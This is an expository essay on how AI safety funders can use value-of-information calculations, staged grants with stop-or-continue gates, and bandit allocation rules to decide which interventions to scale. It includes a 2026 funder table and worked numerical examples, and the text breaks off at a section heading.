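# Staged funding and the value of information in choosing which AI safety interventions to scale

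## What a safety funder is choosing, and when a trial is worth paying for

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because the systems pursue goals their developers never intended. AI companies do some of this work. Much of the rest happens in nonprofits and universities, and a small group of philanthropic funders pays for a good deal of it. These funders have to choose among safety interventions that could grow with more money. An intervention is a line of work meant to reduce risk from AI, such as a training method, an auditing tool or a policy programme.

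A funder who is unsure about an intervention can begin with an exploratory grant, a small grant meant mainly to show whether the intervention deserves more funding. If the results look good, the funder can follow with a scale-up grant, a large sum that expands an intervention already chosen. But a trial takes money, months and staff attention, and some trials could never change what the funder does next. Funders can use decision theory to work out fairly exactly which trials are worth running.

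### Who pays

The most complete public count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 funders as of 1 November 2026. (Manifund runs an open platform for grant proposals and is one of the smaller funders on its own list.)

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
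| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | 1 |
| Five smaller funders together | about $17M | about $53M | 8 |

The 2025 column adds up to about $570 million and the 2026 column to about $1.85 billion, so giving has roughly tripled in a year. Both totals are rough. Some money is counted twice, because one funder on the list gives to another that passes it on. Several entries are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, for example, is based on its June statement that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and by November it had not published a list of them. The totals also miss some money, because Coefficient Giving's public database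 omits some of its largest grants.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for over half of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It says in its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supplies the other $34 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, so the table has more rows than there are independent sources of money.

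Manifund also lists support from governments and companies. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing time, which it values at $250 million, over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. A joint programme of two US agencies offers university teams about $1.5 million each.

Far more money may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, which comes to $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, as Olson reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $130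 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, put the yearly flow at around $40 billion if the new donors spend a tenth of their assets each year, in an interview with Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). His figure builds on an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe.

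The $40 billion estimate covers giving to every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, not just AI safety. According to Olson, Anthropic says that its safety research will continue inside the company and that the new fund is for other kinds of giving. The one use Anthropic has suggested for the fund concerns AI's effects on jobs. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. According to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the big safety funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had all been in the field for some time, and AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

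In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) tried to narrow the broad estimate to AI safety in the strict sense. In this scenario model, the money available rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion that year. The exact numbers deserve little trust. The model starts from $0.22 billion for 2025, less than half the total of Manifund's figures, and Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more in 2026 than the whole field can absorb in 2028 under the model. A narrower definition of safety may explain part of the gap. Still, it is reasonable to worry that money could arrive faster than anyone can work out where it should go.

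### What competes for the money, and who decides

The candidates differ in kind and size. Coefficient Giving's post describes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if its goals are bad. Epoch AI, which collects data on where AI is heading, gets $68 million over three years. Kairos, which began by supporting university groups and now works more broadly to bring people into the field, gets $50 million over two years. Policy work is also a candidate. Astralis pays for governance capacity in Europe and international cooperation in Asia, and Tallinn's priorities include certificates for data centres, liability laws and off-switches. The smallest grants include those from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by November, averaging about $3,000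 each, and usually decides within a week.

The outputs of these interventions have no common measure. A control laboratory produces techniques, a fieldbuilding group produces researchers, and a policy programme may produce a law or nothing. A funder who ranks them is comparing guesses about how much each would reduce risk, and most of those guesses span a wide range.

Few people make those guesses. The staff column in the table adds up to about 140, including people in operations and communications. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on AI-focused teams at Coefficient Giving, or about $23 million of expected giving per person in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people for its work on resilience to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relied on twelve part-time recommenders for a round of 115 grants.

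Part of the reason is that budgets have grown faster than teams can hire. Another part is that Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis find most of their grants through their own research and give little or no weight to unsolicited proposals, so someone has to search for opportunities, form a view of a subfield and talk to the people in it before a grant is made. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on doing more, and has simplified its process so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

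Sources differ on what is scarce. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an August 2026 announcement, argues that organisations able to hire people and run projects are scarce, and that the cost of attempting to found one keeps many from trying. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders, names top talent as the bottleneck. Each of these statements comes from someone recruiting for what they call scarce, which is a reason to discount it somewhat. But the shortages can all be real, and none of them is a shortage of money.

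This means a funder has to count the staff time a trial takes as well as the money. An exploratory grant of $100,000 is a tiny part of a billion-dollar budget, but someone has to find it, assess it, follow it and read the results, and those hours come from the same few staff who investigate the $70 million grants. In a round that closed in July, grantmaking.ai, a new initiative under Manifund, received 581 applications and funded 33, at an average of about $30,000. A funder who wants to run many small trials needs some way of knowing which ones will be worth the staff time.

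### How to price a result

A prior probability is how likely the funder thinks something is before seeing a result, and a posterior probability is how likely the funder thinks it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio links the two: it is how many times more probable the result is if the intervention works than if it does not. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then reads:

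posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the funder's opinion where it was. A ratio of 4 turns even odds into four to one.

The value of information is how much the funder's expected outcome improves because a result can change the choice. It has two main versions. The expected value of perfect information is the gain from learning the truth for certain before choosing. No real trial delivers that, but it sets a ceiling on what any study can be worth. The expected value of sample information is the gain from a particular imperfect study with a known design. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for public health modellers, adds the value of perfect information about just one of several unknowns, which helps in deciding which unknown to study. Health economists use these measures routinely.

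The ideas date from the late 1950s and the 1960s. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, in 1959 Robert Schlaifer measured the value of learning something as an expected gain in money. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued 2000), Raiffa and Schlaifer worked out how to apply utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling. They measured the value of information as a gain in expected utility, which allows for a decision maker who dislikes risk. In 1967 Ronald Howard used the buying price, the most one should pay to learn the answer.

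For a funder who cares only about the average outcome, these measures rank every study in the same order. For a risk-averse funder the rankings can differ, and the paper shows that this happens when separate departments each value their own studies. One department might report the larger gain in utility while another would rationally pay more for its answer. Under the standard forms of utility that the paper examines, the buying price is the same whether a department or headquarters calculates it, provided the department's payoffs are independent of the rest of the organization's and add to them. A foundation with separate policy and technical teams would therefore do better to ask each team what it would pay for a result. The example below assumes a funder who cares only about the average.

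### Two interventions and two trials

Suppose a funder can make one scale-up grant and has two candidates. Intervention A is well understood and worth a sure 10 units of benefit. Intervention B is worth 25 units if its central idea is right and 2 if it is wrong, and the funder's prior probability that it is right is 0.3. The mean value of B is

0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 2 = 8.9

which is less than 10, so a funder who has to decide today picks A.

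Now suppose the funder learns B's true value before choosing. With probability 0.3, B yields 25 and the funder chooses it. With probability 0.7, B turns out to be worse than A, so the funder chooses A and gets 10. The expected outcome is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10 = 14.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 14.5 − 10 = 4.5 units, and a trial that costs more than that is not worth funding, whatever its design.

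A realistic trial makes mistakes. Say B passes with probability 0.8 if the idea is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, so that a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. There are two ways for B to pass:

- The idea is right and B passes: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.
- The idea is wrong and B passes anyway: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

B passes 38 percent of the time in all. After a pass, the posterior probability that the idea is right is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, and the mean value of B rises to about 16.5. The funder switches to B. After a failure the probability drops to about 0.10, B is worth about 4.2, and the funder stays with A. The expected outcome with the trial is

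0.24 × 25 + 0.14 × 2 + 0.62 × 10 = 12.48

so the trial is worth 2.48 units, a little over half of the ceiling.

In 62 percent of cases the intervention fails the trial, and the funder does what it would have done anyway. The trial is still worth paying for, because the gain in the other cases outweighs its cost. More than a third of the passes (0.14 out of 0.38) are false, so a funder who follows the rule perfectly will sometimes scale up an intervention that doesn't work. One such failure is only weak evidence that the rule was wrong.

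The figure of 2.48 also limits how much it is worth spending on the trial. If benefits grow in proportion to money, and the trial comes out of the same budget as the scale-up grant, the trial is worthwhile as long as it uses less than about a fifth of that budget, since 12.48 × 0.8 is just under 10. That allows nearly $10 million for the trial on a $50 million decision, but less than $100,000 on a $500,000 decision, and this has to cover the grantmaker's time as well. Even if the trial is free, the gain disappears if waiting for the result reduces the value of whatever the funder finally picks by a fifth.

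A weaker trial might be one that B passes with probability 0.6 if the idea is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 1.2. A pass raises the probability that B's idea is right from 0.30 to about 0.34, and B's mean value from 8.9 to about 9.8. That is still below 10, so the funder picks A whether B passes or fails, and the trial is worth nothing.

B beats A only when 2 + 23p is greater than 10, where p is the probability that the idea is right. That requires p above 8/23, or odds above 8 to 15. The prior odds are 3 to 7, so a pass can change the choice only if its likelihood ratio is above (8/15)/(3/7) = 56/45, or about 1.24. The weak trial falls just short of this threshold, so it cannot change the decision and has no value for it, however interesting the result is.

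A trial's value depends just as heavily on the funder's prior. The next table varies only the prior and keeps the same payoffs and the better trial (0.8 and 0.2).

| Prior probability that B's idea is right | Choice without a trial | Value of perfect information | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.30 | A | 4.50 | 2.48 |
| 0.35 | B | 5.20 | 3.11 |
| 0.60 | B | 3.20 | 0.76 |
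| 0.80 | B | 1.60 | 0 |

The same trial is worthless to a funder whose prior on B is too low or too high. A funder who gives B a 5 percent chance would need a likelihood ratio of about 10 to change course, which is more than this trial can provide, and a funder who gives it 80 percent would fund B even after a failed trial. With these payoffs, the trial has value only for priors between about 12 and 68 percent, and it is most valuable when A and B are nearly tied in expected value. So two funders with different priors can agree on how accurate a pilot study is and reasonably disagree about paying for it.

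Weak evidence can still add up. If B went through the weaker trial twice, with independent results, two passes would give a combined ratio of 1.44, which clears the threshold. The pair of trials would be worth 0.22 units, although either alone is worth nothing. The gain is small, and it disappears if the second trial repeats the errors of the first. A result may also matter for a different decision, such as another funder's choice or the design of a later study. Those are good reasons to pay for a trial, but the funder should be able to name the decision.

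This arithmetic also assumes that the funder knows the pass rates, will act on the result, and has counted everything it loses by waiting. Each of these assumptions is open to dispute in AI safety, and funders and theorists disagree about how to proceed. Supporters of staged funding would pay for work in instalments, deciding on each one only after seeing what the last produced. Others would use a statistical rule to shift money towards whichever interventions are doing well as results come in. A third group would rely on a programme manager, with authority to choose, redirect and end projects, to judge evidence that no formula captures. Others would commit large sums early to people they believe in, as Coefficient Giving did with $160 million for the new research organisation Resolution, on the view that getting proof first would not justify the delay.

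## The case for paying in stages and keeping the right to stop

Supporters of staged funding put a gate between instalments, where the funder uses a stated test to decide whether to stop, continue or enlarge the project. Economists say that a funder in this position holds a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to invest later, when more information is available. They borrowed the idea from finance, where an option lets an investor buy a share later at a price fixed today, or decline to buy if the share is then worth less than that price.

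### Why a losing project can deserve its first stage

The right to walk away can turn a project that looks like a loss into one worth starting. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, gives a small example. A project needs $1 to begin. There is an even chance that the first dollar finishes it, and an even chance that finishing takes another $4. The completed project is worth $2.80. A funder who must commit to the whole thing expects to pay 1 + 0.5 × 4 = $3, so the project loses 20 cents on average. A funder who can stop will pay the first dollar and give up if the job needs another $4, since the result is worth only $2.80. The expected outcome is now

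0.5 × 2.80 − 1 = +$0.40

The project is the same in both calculations. The 60-cent improvement is an even chance of avoiding a further loss of $1.20.

Here the cost is uncertain. In most safety research the bigger unknown is the benefit, and the same reasoning applies. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, worked through a project with two stages, both of which the funder must pay for before collecting anything. The first stage moves the estimated benefit up or down by the same amount, with equal probability. If the project as a whole has an expected loss, their condition for paying for the first stage anyway comes to this:

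size of the first-stage movement > expected loss on the whole project + cost of the first stage

Suppose a project's two stages cost $1 million and $8 million and its expected benefit is $7 million. Committing to both stages has an expected loss of $2 million. If the funder can stop after the first stage, that stage is worth paying for when its results are equally likely to raise or lower the estimated benefit by some amount over $3 million. Half the time the results are bad, and the funder stops with nothing to show for the first $1 million. The option to stop justifies that spending, even though it may look wasted afterwards.

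### When to stop

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, extended this to a project that the funder can review at any moment. The work goes through its stages in a fixed order. Money goes out as the work proceeds and never comes back, and the benefit arrives only if every stage is complete. Three numbers describe the project at any point:

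- C, the expected cost of finishing it from here;
- μ, the current estimate of its benefit;
- σ, the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how far the remaining work could move that estimate.

Each stage spends part of the remaining expected cost, C, and reveals a little more about the benefit. The estimate μ moves up or down, and σ shrinks because there is less left to learn. To get an explicit formula, Roberts and Weitzman assume that beliefs about the benefit are normally distributed, that the funder cares only about average outcomes, and that σ shrinks in proportion to C, so that half the spread remains when half the expected cost remains.

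Without the right to stop, the funder should go ahead when μ is greater than C. With it, the funder should continue as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y ~ N(0, σ²)

Y is a normally distributed quantity with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is its average over all values at or above μ. Weitzman and colleagues admit that there is no simple story behind the formula. But it is easy to calculate, and it gives a cutoff for μ below which the funder should stop. For a project with $10 million still to spend, the cutoffs are:

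| Standard deviation of the benefit (σ) | σ divided by C | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $10.0M |
| $5M | 0.5 | $7.9M |
| $10M | 1 | $3.0M |
| $12.5M | 1.25 | about $0 |
| $20M | 2 | −$10.4M |

The first row is the ordinary test of benefit against cost. Further down, the funder accepts worse and worse prospects, and once σ exceeds about 1.25 times C, the cutoff is negative. The funder will then pay to continue even when the finished product would probably be worse than what it replaces, because the estimate might improve. The funder won't finish the project unless it does.

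The formula also gives the value of the right to stop. In the third row, where the expected benefit is $8 million, the project loses $2 million on average as a single commitment but is worth about $1.15 million with continuous review.

The cutoff is a fixed multiple of the remaining cost, so it moves toward zero as the money is spent. In the second row it falls from $7.9 million to about $4 million by the halfway point, and a project whose results are merely as expected clears it easily. In the last row it rises from −$10.4 million to −$5.2 million, so a long shot that began at −$8 million has to stop at that point if its results have been no better than expected.

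Roberts and Weitzman also looked at other patterns of learning. In aircraft development, cheap wind-tunnel tests on small models remove a lot of uncertainty early, so the funder should be lenient at first. If every dollar spent yields the same amount of information, the cutoff for a very expensive project is close to the ordinary test. A funder who can choose the order of the work should start with the stages that yield the most information per dollar. The model leaves out sudden breakthroughs, so it is a poor guide to a research agenda that might produce nothing for three years and then succeed within a week.

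Another version covers the choice between two projects, like interventions A and B in the earlier example. If the two look equally good and any uncertainty remains, the funder should pay to learn more, whatever the research costs. This result assumes the funder can buy information in arbitrarily small amounts. Real trials have a minimum size, so a funder still has to check that the trial is worth its price.

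### Public money for synthetic fuels

Weitzman and colleagues applied the formula to the 1980 debate over whether the US government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. They thought the better question was whether the fuel looked promising enough to justify investigating it further. The public was instead debating a crash programme to build an industry producing one or two million barrels a day.

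They estimated that $10 billion in subsidies would pay for three to five full-sized plants, each using a different process. Running the plants would remove uncertainty about the eventual cost with a standard deviation of $10 a barrel. They assumed an industry of one million barrels a day, ten years away, and a real interest rate of 5 percent. Over the industry's whole discounted output, $10 a barrel comes to about $39 billion, so σ is nearly four times C. By the formula, it is then worth starting as long as the expected cost of the fuel is no more than $11 a barrel above the price of oil.

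Weitzman and colleagues put the fuel at $44 a barrel and oil at $30, so the actual gap was $14. If the gap stayed the same, the government should not begin. But the decision depended on the gap in 1990. If only the cost of the coal followed oil prices, the gap would shrink to $11 as long as real oil prices rose by at least 1.5 percent a year. If half the fuel's cost followed oil prices, they would have to rise by at least 3.2 percent a year. Weitzman and colleagues thought this plausible and recommended starting, but warned the government to drop the programme if expectations failed to improve for some time.

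The weakest input was the $10 standard deviation, which they pieced together from published remarks and conversations with energy specialists. The cutoff is more sensitive to it than to the size of the subsidy. The cutoff also depends on the number of reviews. With only one, held after all the money is spent, every cutoff they calculated fell by more than half. They suspected that three or four reviews would do nearly as well as continuous review, which is encouraging for funders who can't keep reopening every grant.

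In 1980, Congress founded the Synthetic Fuels Corporation with an allotment of $88 billion and production targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. Oil prices began to fall in mid-1982, companies pulled out, and a law signed in December 1985 abolished the corporation from April 1986. Hans Landsberg of the research institute Resources for the Future argued in *The Death of Synfuels* (1986) that learning should have been the main goal and that the targets distorted the effort.

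Nobody tried the staged version, so we can't tell from this history whether it would have gone well. The government could have used pilot plants to learn what the fuel would cost, but not to learn the future price of oil, which caused much of the loss. Still, staging could have limited that loss. Some of the corporation's contracts already worked that way. Its price guarantees cost nothing until a plant produced fuel, so the government's losses were confined to loans and loan guarantees, such as the $1.5 billion guarantee for a gas plant in North Dakota.

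### A $5 million grant that can grow to $108 million

Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research has proposed a series of increasingly large grants for automated safety research, in which AI systems do much of the work and a successful project could use very large amounts of computing. The first grant might be $5 million for a year, with $2 million for salaries and overhead and $3 million for computing. Before the grant begins, the funder and the researchers agree on a scaling condition, the evidence that would justify spending more. It could be a graph showing that a measurable proxy for the safety benefit keeps improving as spending rises. If the project meets the condition, it gets $14 million and a new milestone. If it meets that too, it gets $108 million.

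Suppose a project has a 0.3 chance of passing the first gate and, if it passes, a 0.5 chance of passing the second. These probabilities are only for illustration. Expected spending is

5 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 108 = $25.4 million

compared with $127 million for a funder who commits to all three grants at once. About $92 million of the difference comes from the last grant, which the staged funder makes only 15 percent of the time.

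Assume for now that the gates make no mistakes, so every project that passes both succeeds and every project they stop would have failed. The chance of success is then 15 percent whether the project is funded in stages or all at once. The single commitment breaks even if a success is worth $127 million / 0.15, or about $847 million. The ladder breaks even at $25.4 million / 0.15, or about $169 million. If a success is worth an amount between those figures, the project is worth funding in stages but not all at once.

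A project that was worth starting is also worth continuing each time it passes a gate, because the value a success must have for the remaining grants to break even falls. It is $136 million after the first gate and $108 million after the second. None of these figures includes the staff time spent on the reviews.

### Gates that make mistakes

Real gates let some bad projects through and stop some good ones. Suppose the method has to work at small scale (probability 0.3) and then at large scale (probability 0.5 if it works at small scale). Each gate tests one of these conditions and, like the better trial in the earlier example, passes 80 percent of projects that meet it and 20 percent of those that don't. The errors at the two gates are independent.

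| Arrangement | Expected spending | Chance of a funded success | Break-even value of a success | Net gain if a success is worth $400M | Net gain if a success is worth $2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single commitment | $127M | 15% | $847M | −$67M | $173M |
| Ladder, no errors | $25.4M | 15% | $169M | $35M | $275M |
| Ladder, false passes only | $33.6M | 15% | $224M | $26M | $266M |
| Ladder, false stops only | $18.7M | 9.6% | $195M | $20M | $173M |
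| Ladder, both errors | $26.3M | 9.6% | $274M | $12M | $166M |

With both kinds of error, the ladder costs about as much as before but produces over a third fewer successes. If each success is worth $400 million, the net gain falls by about two thirds. More than a third of the $108 million grants now go to projects that don't work.

Staging helps less if both gates miss the same failures. If every project that passes the first gate despite not working even at small scale also passes the second, the break-even value rises from $274 million to $400 million. This could easily happen when both gates rely on the same proxy measure, especially if researchers learn to improve the measure without improving safety. If each gate is no better than a coin toss, the break-even value is $1.04 billion, which is worse than committing everything at the start.

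False passes waste at most the size of the grants, but a false stop loses the whole value of a success, so the loss from a false stop grows with that value. Once a success is worth more than about $1.9 billion, the single commitment does better than the ladder with both errors. A funder who thinks a working method would noticeably reduce the risk of a catastrophe could easily value it above that.

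But the funder can make the gates easier to pass. Suppose a lower pass mark on the same tests lets through 95 percent of the projects that meet each condition and half of those that don't. Expected spending rises to $55 million and the chance of a funded success to 13.5 percent. If a success is worth $2 billion, the net gain is $216 million, more than with either the stricter ladder or the single commitment. The single commitment has the higher net gain only if a success is worth more than about $4.9 billion. That threshold doesn't include what the funder loses by waiting for results.

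Mistakes of this kind may help explain why companies rarely use formal real-options methods. Posen, Leiblein and Chen (2014), in *Real Real Options*, argue that the standard theory greatly overstates the value firms can get from flexibility, because it assumes that managers have precise information when they decide and act on it correctly. Their evidence is a computational model whose predictions roughly fit anecdotes about managers, so it is suggestive at best. But the table shows the same effect, even though it assumes that the funder always follows the gate's result.

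### Which kinds of uncertainty help

In finance, more uncertainty makes an option more valuable. In research, whether it does depends on what the uncertainty is about and when it goes away, though people often say the same rule applies.

Pindyck calls uncertainty technical when it goes away only if somebody does the work. This kind is a reason to begin, because the funder learns nothing by waiting. Other uncertainty goes away with time, whether or not anyone invests, and it can be a reason to hold off. In Pindyck's second example, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, and next period it will cost either $2 or $4 with equal probability. Investing now gains 20 cents. Waiting, and then investing only if the cost falls, gains 0.5 × $1.20 = 60 cents on average. For a safety funder, the uncertainty about whether a new auditing method works at all is mostly technical, while the future price of computing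 will become clear without any grant.

A funder may not learn until years after the final payment whether AI companies will adopt a finished method. In Roberts and Weitzman's model, this uncertainty doesn't affect when to stop, because no stage of the research can reduce it. Uncertainty about running costs doesn't affect it either, but only because they assume that past costs reveal nothing about future ones. In Pindyck's model, a project's early costs help predict its later ones, which makes the right to stop worth more.

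Huchzermeier and Loch (2001), in *Project Management Under Risk*, added another option at each review, so managers can abandon a project or spend extra to correct its course. They found that more variability can make flexibility less valuable, for instance when it resolves only after the last decision. Santiago and Vakili (2004), in *Value of Flexibility in Managing R&D Projects Revisited*, used the same set-up and got different results. They found no general rule for how the value of flexibility changes with uncertainty about how development will go, or about how good the product must be to satisfy the market. In one of their examples, raising the standard deviation of the market's requirement from almost nothing to 3 increased the value of flexibility from 0 to 13.04, but raising it to 4 reduced the value to 12.68. In another, the value fell slightly before it rose. They could prove a positive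 result only for uncertainty about the size of the payoff. More of this uncertainty increases either the total value of the project or the value of flexibility.

How good a safety method needs to be also depends on what future AI systems can do, which nobody knows in advance. Uncertainty in the field is therefore a weak argument for staging by itself.

### What makes a series of payments an option

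Splitting a grant into instalments creates an option only if the funder can abandon the project. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that all the flexibility comes from this ability, and that abandoning a project is hard because nobody can prove that it has failed. A missed milestone shows only that a team didn't reach a particular result with the time and money it had. The team can always say that it needs another year, or that the work has turned up something more promising. The more new directions a project can take, the harder it is to say when it should end.

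Adner and Levinthal conclude that flexibility between projects requires rigidity within them. The funder has to fix the criteria and the deadline in advance. Hobbhahn's scaling condition fixes the criteria, and a one-year grant could supply the deadline if the funder treats the end of the year as final. The US energy research agency ARPA-E also uses options to stop or extend its projects. The drawback of rigid rules is that a team that misses its target may have found something valuable that nobody thought to write into the agreement, and the rules will end that work too. The funder could reduce this loss by letting the team apply again with the new idea as a separate project, which would compete with other candidates for the money.

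### Why option prices don't carry over to grants

A staged grant resembles an option, but that doesn't justify calculating its value with the Black-Scholes formula, which traders use to price financial options. The formula works because a trader can reproduce the option's payoff by buying and selling the underlying share, so the price doesn't depend on how anyone feels about risk. Pindyck uses a similar method for investments whose costs move with the price of some traded asset. Without such an asset, he notes, there is no theory for choosing the right discount rate unless one makes assumptions about the risk preferences of managers or shareholders.

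No traded asset tracks whether an AI auditing method works. Adner and Levinthal add that an investor can see a share's market value at any time, while a research funder has no outside price to consult. They also point out that the holder of a financial option can't improve the share by working on it, whereas a research grant is meant to improve the project it funds. Most research options also have no expiry date. Since option-pricing formulas give longer options a higher value, a funder could make a project look better just by assuming that it can stay open longer.

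A safety grant also pays off in reduced risk, and an option formula would need a dollar value for that reduction before it could produce a price. With the break-even calculation, the funder only has to judge whether a success is worth more than a threshold. For Hobbhahn's ladder, with the illustrative probabilities used here, that threshold is $169 million, or $274 million if the gates make both kinds of error.

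## The case for moving money by rule as results come in

A gate helps a funder decide when to stop one project. A funder with eight candidates also has to decide which to test first and how to divide the money among those that remain. Statisticians call this a bandit problem. Someone repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value, and each try uses resources and provides information about the option tried. The options are called arms, after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.

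Supporters of this approach would use a written rule to set each round of grants based on the results so far. For some versions of the problem, mathematicians have proved that a particular rule does at least as well on average as any other. The proofs depend on conditions that safety grants only partly meet.

### Which candidate to test first

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version in which each option needs only one test. A searcher faces a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a known cost of opening. The searcher opens them one at a time in any order, stops at will, and keeps only the best prize found. Weitzman gave each box an index, z, which is the sure prize that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If opening takes no time, z solves

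cost of opening = average amount by which the prize exceeds z (counting zero when it doesn't)

The best strategy is to open the boxes in order from highest index to lowest, and to stop once the best prize found is higher than the index of every unopened box.

In the earlier example, intervention A was worth a sure 10, and B was worth 25 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise. Suppose a trial of B costs 1 and reveals its true value. B's index z then solves 0.3(25 − z) = 1, so z is about 21.7. A is equivalent to an open box containing 10, so its index is 10. B's index is higher, so the funder should test B before accepting A, even though B has the lower mean (8.9). If the trial has the same error rates as the better trial in that example, B's index falls to about 13.9, which is still above 10.

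The index in the first calculation would be the same whether B were worth 0, 2 or 9 when the idea is wrong, because the only reason to open a box now is the chance of a prize good enough to end the search. Long shots therefore get higher indexes than safer candidates with the same expected net gain. For example, suppose two candidates have trials that cost 1 each. One has an even chance of being worth 6, the other has a 5 percent chance of being worth 60, and both are worth nothing if they fail. Each has an expected net gain of 2, but their indexes are 4 and 40.

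Weitzman's example has two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But omega has the higher index (58.0 against 55.8), so the right plan is to develop it first. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, gives a version of this example in which a searcher who opens the safer box first will open the riskier one next whatever the first contains, so the first opening doesn't help with the next decision. The gain from the right order can be small, though. In Weitzman's example, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9.

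The rule is also fragile. If the firm can afford to develop only one technology, it should pick alpha, and the index gives the wrong answer. The rule also assumes that the searcher has to open a box before taking its prize, but a funder can scale up an intervention without a trial. Weitzman left out tests that run in parallel, research the funder can abandon partway, and boxes whose contents are related. He thought something like his rule should still hold with these complications, but acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking.

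### Rules for options that pay while they teach

Weitzman's searcher collects nothing until the search is over. In the standard bandit problem every try also brings a reward, so the chooser has to balance learning about new options against using the best one known so far. The classic solution, which Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015), in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, date to 1979, is the Gittins index. For each option it is

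index = the largest possible value of (expected discounted reward) / (expected discounted time)

where the chooser is free to pick the best rule for giving up on the option. The chooser always tries the option with the highest index.

Suppose A produces 10 units of benefit for every year of funding. B has a 30 percent chance of being based on a correct idea, and produces 25 a year if the idea is right and 2 a year if it is wrong. One year of funding shows whether it is right. The funder counts next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, so a permanent stream of 25 a year is worth 250. The best plan for B is to fund it for a year and continue only if the idea is right. Under that plan, the expected discounted benefit is 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 2 = 76.4, and the expected discounted time is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 years. B's index is the ratio of the two, about 20.6, while A's is 10. Even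 a funder who counts next year's benefits at only half of this year's should start with B, whose index is then 12.6.

The Gittins index maximises total discounted reward, including the rewards earned while learning. It does so only if the options are independent, each option stays the same while nobody is trying it, and the funder tries one option at a time. Burtini and colleagues add that the index is hard to compute outside a limited set of cases.

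The classical bandit model also assumes that a funder learns about an option only by backing it. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024) drop that assumption in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*. In their model, an investor puts money into one of two projects while studying either of them, and learns only from the studying. They mention charitable giving as a case where the donation itself often reveals little. If both projects are uncertain, no index calculated for each project separately can reliably identify the best one to study. The less promising project can be the one worth studying, because good news about the project the investor already backs wouldn't change where the money goes. The investor in this model always ends up with the better project, whereas the chooser in the classical model can settle permanently on the worse one. This is a reason to pay for independent tests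 of interventions the funder doesn't yet support.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is much easier to use. The chooser estimates the probability that each option is the best, and tries each option with that probability. If three interventions have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, a funder with $10 million would give them $9 million, $800,000 and $200,000. The method needs a prior, a statistical model of the results, and results that arrive before the next decision. The goal is to minimise regret, the total shortfall compared with having picked the best option every time. Regret under Thompson sampling grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries, and no method can improve on that rate in the long run.

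### Why a scale-up decision calls for a different rule

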